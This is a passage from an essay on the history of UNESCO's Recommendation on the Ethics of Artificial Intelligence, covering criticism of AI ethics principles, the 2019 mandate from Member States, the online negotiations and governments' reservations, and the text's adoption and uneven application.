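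At the same session Amandeep Singh Gill, who directed the staff of a UN panel on digital cooperation, defended a role for ethics alongside law. He called law a floor and ethics a ceiling, and said that ethical norms can influence a technology early in its development, before the law reaches it. Gill was right that legislation is usually late. His answer works for developers who want to behave well and need guidance, but Hochschild Drummond was worried about developers who don't want to behave well.

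The best-known academic criticism appeared a few months after the COMEST study. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles or similar statements. Many had settled on principles close to those of medical ethics, and he asked whether what had worked for doctors would work for AI developers. He found four differences:

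- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders.
- Medicine has a long professional history, in which scandals led to stricter standards. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition.
- Hospitals have ethics committees and precedents that turn a principle into a decision. AI developers had no proven method of doing this.
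- A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. A software engineer usually needs no licence, so expulsion from a professional body does not end a career.

Mittelstadt also argued that agreement on words such as "fairness" and "dignity" conceals disagreement about what they mean. People discover the disagreement only when they try to apply the words, and by then the decision is up to the developer. He cited research on professional codes in general, which found that a code has no measurable effect unless an organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it.

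His evidence concerns companies and professions, whereas UNESCO's texts address states. Only governments can impose several of his remedies, such as binding accountability and licences for people who build high-risk systems, and a Recommendation could ask them to do so. But vague terms are a greater problem among states than within a profession. Almost any government can accept the group's principle that AI should be "in line with democratic principles", because governments of very different kinds call themselves democratic.

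Defenders of principles have replied in several ways. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) argues that principles, unlike rules, leave room for judgement, so critics who complain that principles do not dictate an answer are asking for rules. The point is fair but does not fully answer Mittelstadt, who did not object to judgement but asked who would exercise it and who would check the result.

Work on auditing offers a more practical answer. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) concedes that AI principles are vague and provide little accountability, and proposes that a company's internal auditors test each system against the company's declared principles before release. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) treats principles as neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for ethical AI, but as a promising contribution when they are part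 of a workable framework. Both proposals give principles a definite use, but they require a company willing to do the checking or a regulator able to compel it.

*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) raises a different doubt, about whether AI needs new principles at all. Hospitals and schools already have norms, and a general code for "AI" may distract people from applying them. The COMEST group partly avoided this problem by going through UNESCO's fields one at a time, although its 12 principles apply to AI everywhere.

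Yilma's *From Principles to Process* (2025) compares AI principles with the earlier internet rights charters that activists and governments wrote. Many of these charters followed Edward Snowden's 2013 surveillance revelations, and interest in them then faded. Yilma concludes that AI principles will also fall into disuse unless a lasting institution keeps clarifying them and gives them legitimacy. UNESCO can do much of this because it has permanent staff and a fixed calendar on which governments must return to the subject. This is a better reason to choose a Recommendation than the hope that reports will expose offenders.

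Principles can also help bring about laws. Yilma points out that ethics guidelines came before the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, but that few places outside Europe have followed with legislation.

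## How Member States gave the mandate in 2019

### The Executive Board's debate

In April 2019 the Secretariat put its legal and technical study before the Executive Board as document 206 EX/42, with the COMEST study attached. The Board had to decide whether to place the proposal on the agenda of the General Conference that November. The Secretariat argued in its study, which UNESCO reprinted for the Conference, that lasting solutions are possible only at world level because AI crosses borders. It did not estimate what a Recommendation would cost. Because money was short, it suggested that voluntary contributions could pay for part of the work.

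The Board accepted most of Azoulay's case. Members thanked her for bringing such a topical subject to UNESCO, agreed that AI systems can carry the bias of their data, and concluded that it was time to start work on a Recommendation. They also observed that no internationally accepted ethical framework covered all uses of AI, which was fair in April. The Secretariat sent this observation to all Member States in document 40 C/67, dated 30 July 2019. It did not update the observation, although 42 countries had adopted the OECD's principles by then.

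The Board's formal decision was more cautious than its discussion. It put the item on the agenda and recommended that the Conference ask for a draft Recommendation, but it made its advice on consultations conditional on the Conference approving the proposal.

### What the Board asked for

Board members attached several requests to their support. The decision itself includes the requests for face-to-face consultations between governments, a report on other organisations' work, and attention to developing countries' fear of a wider digital divide. The requests for African participation and for money from the regular budget appear only in the Secretariat's summary of the debate, so they carried less formal weight.

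Members wanted enough in-person meetings of government experts at UNESCO's headquarters. Under Azoulay's plan, independent experts would write the first draft, governments would comment in writing, and the Secretariat would work the comments into the text. That would let the Secretariat decide what became of each comment, whereas a delegate in a negotiation can hold up a sentence until others agree to change it. The rules provide for a committee of government experts only if the Conference asks for one, so this request probably did more than any other to keep the final wording in governments' hands. The Board also asked for a process open to companies and civil society but "clearly intergovernmental", meaning that these groups could advise but governments would decide.

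The Board asked Azoulay to report at its next session on other international bodies' work on AI. She had argued that scattered initiatives left a gap for UNESCO to fill, and the report would let members check this before the Conference met. Concern about overlap continued after the mandate. In July 2020 a UN committee approved a joint contribution to UNESCO's draft, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*. UNESCO had led the drafting of the contribution, with the ITU, the International Labour Organization, UNICEF and others. This reduced the risk of conflict within the UN, but UNESCO's closest competitor, the OECD, is outside the UN.

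The Board was more specific about the digital divide than Azoulay had been. She had talked mostly about giving poorer countries a voice and a part in developing AI. The decision lists the transfer of AI technology, training, education and access to data, which richer countries or their companies would have to provide, though a non-binding text cannot make them do so. The list did put development on the agenda alongside bias and privacy before the experts began drafting.

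Azoulay would appoint the expert group that would do the writing, and members asked for experts from Africa and other developing regions to be involved. Under the timetable in 40 C/67, governments would be invited to propose candidates, which gave them some influence over her choice.

Many members also stressed that writing norms was a statutory duty of UNESCO, so the regular budget should fund it. All Member States approve that budget, while voluntary contributions come from a few donors, who may have their own hopes for the text. These members preferred regular funding but also welcomed voluntary contributions.

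### The draft resolution and the final wording

The draft resolution in 40 C/67 had three operative paragraphs. In the first, the Conference would declare it "timely and relevant" for UNESCO to write a standard-setting text on AI ethics, and choose a Recommendation as its form. In the second, it would ask the Director-General to ensure enough face-to-face intergovernmental consultations on the text. In the third, it would invite her to submit a draft at its 41st session, in 2021.

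The Conference adopted the text as 40 C/Resolution 37. Quotations in UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), an account of the later negotiations, match the first paragraph of the draft, and the report's summary of the third paragraph also agrees with the draft. The adopted wording of the second paragraph is less certain because the rapporteur paraphrased it as a request for "a sufficient number of intergovernmental consultations", without the draft's words "face-to-face". The rapporteur was writing after two rounds of online meetings, so the omission does not prove that the Conference dropped the condition.

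The first paragraph of the 2019 resolution called the work timely and relevant, and the third invited the Director-General to submit a draft. Later accounts made this sound more like an order. The preamble of the adopted text, in UNESCO's *Recommandation sur l’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle* (2022), describes the resolution as charging her with preparing the instrument. The difference mattered little in practice, because under UNESCO's rules a decision of this kind starts the drafting.

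The mandate set the draft's subject, form and date, but it did not list principles, define AI or require the draft to follow the COMEST study. The draft's preamble mentioned the digital divide, human rights and sustainable development as concerns. Governments had not promised to adopt the draft Azoulay brought them in 2021.

### The General Conference of November 2019

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke on 12 November, the first day of the Conference (United Nations, *PARIS / UNESCO GUTERRES*, 2019). He described technology as one of five fractures in the world, saying it could greatly improve people's lives but could also widen the digital divide, spread cybercrime and bring lethal autonomous weapons. In the text published by the United Nations, he welcomed the fact that the Conference "seems to be close to launching a process" on the ethics of AI and commended UNESCO for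 taking up the challenge. In a progress report the following year, UNESCO (2020) wrote that he had congratulated the agency when Member States decided to launch the process. He did praise UNESCO, but before the decision, and the speech may have been meant partly as encouragement.

Sources disagree on the date of the decision. Public Radio of Armenia, citing the Canadian newspaper *Les Affaires*, put it on Thursday 21 November, while Digital Policy Alert's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* records a vote on 26 November. Most likely, a committee of the Conference approved the text first and the full Conference confirmed it some days later.

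UNESCO called the decision unanimous, "on the part of countries with very different positions on these issues". Neither the press report nor UNESCO's own summary of the session mentions a reservation by any state. But unanimity was easy because the resolution settled nothing about the content, so a government that wanted strong language on human rights and one that wanted to weaken it could both vote to begin. The Danish Ministry of Children and Education (2019), which included rights among its priorities for the session, described some of the politics. This was the first session since the United States had left, and the ministry saw other members moving to fill the gap. It found China and Russia remarkably active, particularly on AI.

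Azoulay presented the mandate as part of UNESCO's recovery. The Conference had approved a budget of $534.6 million, a 3 per cent rise, after two decades of what she called cuts and setbacks. "The world needs more UNESCO, not less UNESCO," she said at the close, and she named AI ethics first among the initiatives that showed why, according to UNESCO Uganda's *Outcomes of the 40th General Conference 12-27 November 2019*. The same session also ordered a Recommendation on open science. The summary calls the planned AI text "the first normative instrument" on the ethics of AI, but the OECD already had one, so "first global" would have been more defensible.

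### From the mandate to the vote

The timetable in 40 C/67 allowed for two years of work, with little slack. The pandemic began three months into it, and UNESCO still kept almost every date:

| Stage | Plan of July 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts write a first draft | Five-day meeting in April 2020 | 24 experts, appointed in March 2020, worked online until May |
| Public and regional consultations | May to July 2020 | June to August 2020 |
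| Governments receive the draft | September 2020 | September 2020 |
| Governments comment in writing | By 31 December 2020 | 48 Member States and two observers did so |
| First session of government experts | April 2021 | 26–30 April 2021, online |
| Extra talks between the sessions | None | 12 days over three weeks |
| Second session of government experts | June 2021 | 21–25 June 2021, online |
| General Conference votes | Autumn 2021 | Adopted on 23 November 2021 |

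The expert group was to hold its first meeting on 20–24 April 2020, according to IEN Europe's *UNESCO to develop the first global normative on the ethics of AI*. In its working paper for that meeting, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), the UNESCO Secretariat asked for a complete first draft by the end of the month. The experts took six weeks, still very short for a text of this scope. The Secretariat then consulted experts from 155 countries, the public through an online survey, and companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to UNESCO (2020).

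The work relied more on voluntary contributions than many Board members had wanted. Japan supported the experts' work and the second intergovernmental session. The Netherlands and Kuwait supported the first session, and a Saudi foundation helped with Arabic interpretation. UNESCO's acknowledgements do not give the regular budget's share, so the members' request to use that budget may have been partly met.

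Both sessions of government experts took place online, although the Board had asked for them to be held in person in Paris. The request for enough consultations was more fully met. The April session got through only a small part of the draft, so the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, added informal talks in which delegates worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. These talks lasted over 40 hours and drew 130 experts from 70 countries. In the rapporteur's words, member states "were always in control". The talks had no power to decide anything, and any state could reopen a point at the June session.

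It is hard to know whether meetings in Paris would have produced a different text. Delegates lost the private conversations in which they often settle disputes, but officials in distant capitals could take part without travelling. The two formal sessions drew about 300 participants from 102 of UNESCO's 193 members. The rapporteur's report records many complaints about wording and none about the format. It also lists the United States as an observer, so the country could follow the negotiation although it had no vote.

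### What governments changed, and their reservations

The disagreements that the 2019 resolution had left open emerged in these talks. Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis" in the paragraph inviting states to apply the text. Several delegations thought this was already clear, but they agreed. Many states stressed during the negotiations that the text was voluntary, according to Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*. Russia also objected to the section on monitoring, which it considered premature and too concerned with evaluation. Other governments kept the section, pointing out that UNESCO would work only with interested states.

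Russia and Iran tried and failed to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights. Both also recorded doubts about the protection of whistle-blowers, which they said had no equivalent in their law. Pressure also came from governments that were not authoritarian. The United Kingdom and Singapore would have preferred the older wording on privacy from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Delegates kept privacy as a right but agreed not to describe access to information, or being told about algorithmic processing, as rights. A citizen who wants to know whether a program made a decision about them can therefore cite only a principle in the Recommendation, not a right.

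The Board's concerns about development and duplication also affected the wording. Iran and others secured a reference to the 1986 UN declaration on the right to development. Governments moved a long list of other organisations' work, including the OECD's principles, from the preamble to an annex of the rapporteur's report, because they wanted to avoid lists that would be incomplete or soon out of date. The adopted preamble acknowledges in general terms that other frameworks exist, so a ministry has to work out for itself how UNESCO's advice fits with the OECD's.

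### What survived of the COMEST study

The draft that governments negotiated had four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, whereas the COMEST group had proposed twelve principles. The draft combined transparency and explainability, which COMEST had listed separately, into one principle. Under it, governments kept a provision that a serious threat to human rights may require the sharing of code or datasets, a stronger demand than COMEST's request for some insight into how a system works. Singapore objected that the provision did not specify who should receive the code, and that sharing it could harm privacy, intellectual property and security.

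COMEST's principle of autonomy, which called for human control at all times, is closest to "human oversight and determination". Oversight is the easier of the two to achieve. To uphold this principle, governments kept a provision that AI systems should not have legal personality. Japan thought it unwise to close the discussion because the question might become relevant later.

The study's influence is clearest in the structure of the text. The third paragraph cites the study by name in introducing education, science, culture and communication as UNESCO's central fields. Of the study's eight areas of concern, culture, communication, gender equality and the environment each have a policy chapter, and education shares one with research. Peace and Africa have no chapters of their own, but African thought did enter the text through a paragraph on living in peaceful and interconnected societies.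 When the United Kingdom asked for the paragraph's source, the answer was Ubuntu, a philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. Many other lists contained similar principles, so a shared heading does not prove that the experts took it from COMEST. But some direct influence is very likely, because the Secretariat had given them the commission's proposals as a starting point.

### Adoption and use

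The General Conference adopted the Recommendation in Paris on 23 November 2021. Azoulay said that it gave states "the responsibility to apply it at their level" and that UNESCO would ask them to report regularly, according to UN News (2021). The text rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of the states adopting it were known to carry out such surveillance.

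In 2026 states still apply the Recommendation only as far as they choose, and the fact that all of them adopted it is little evidence of how many apply it. In February 2024 more than 80 representatives of national commissions for UNESCO compared their experience of applying it at an online seminar held by the German, South Korean and Slovenian commissions, according to iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The seminar is evidence of interest, but not of changed laws or less surveillance. The Secretariat expected states to report about every four years, which would put the first full round around the end of 2025. Those reports would be the obvious basis for counting the states that apply the text in 2026.
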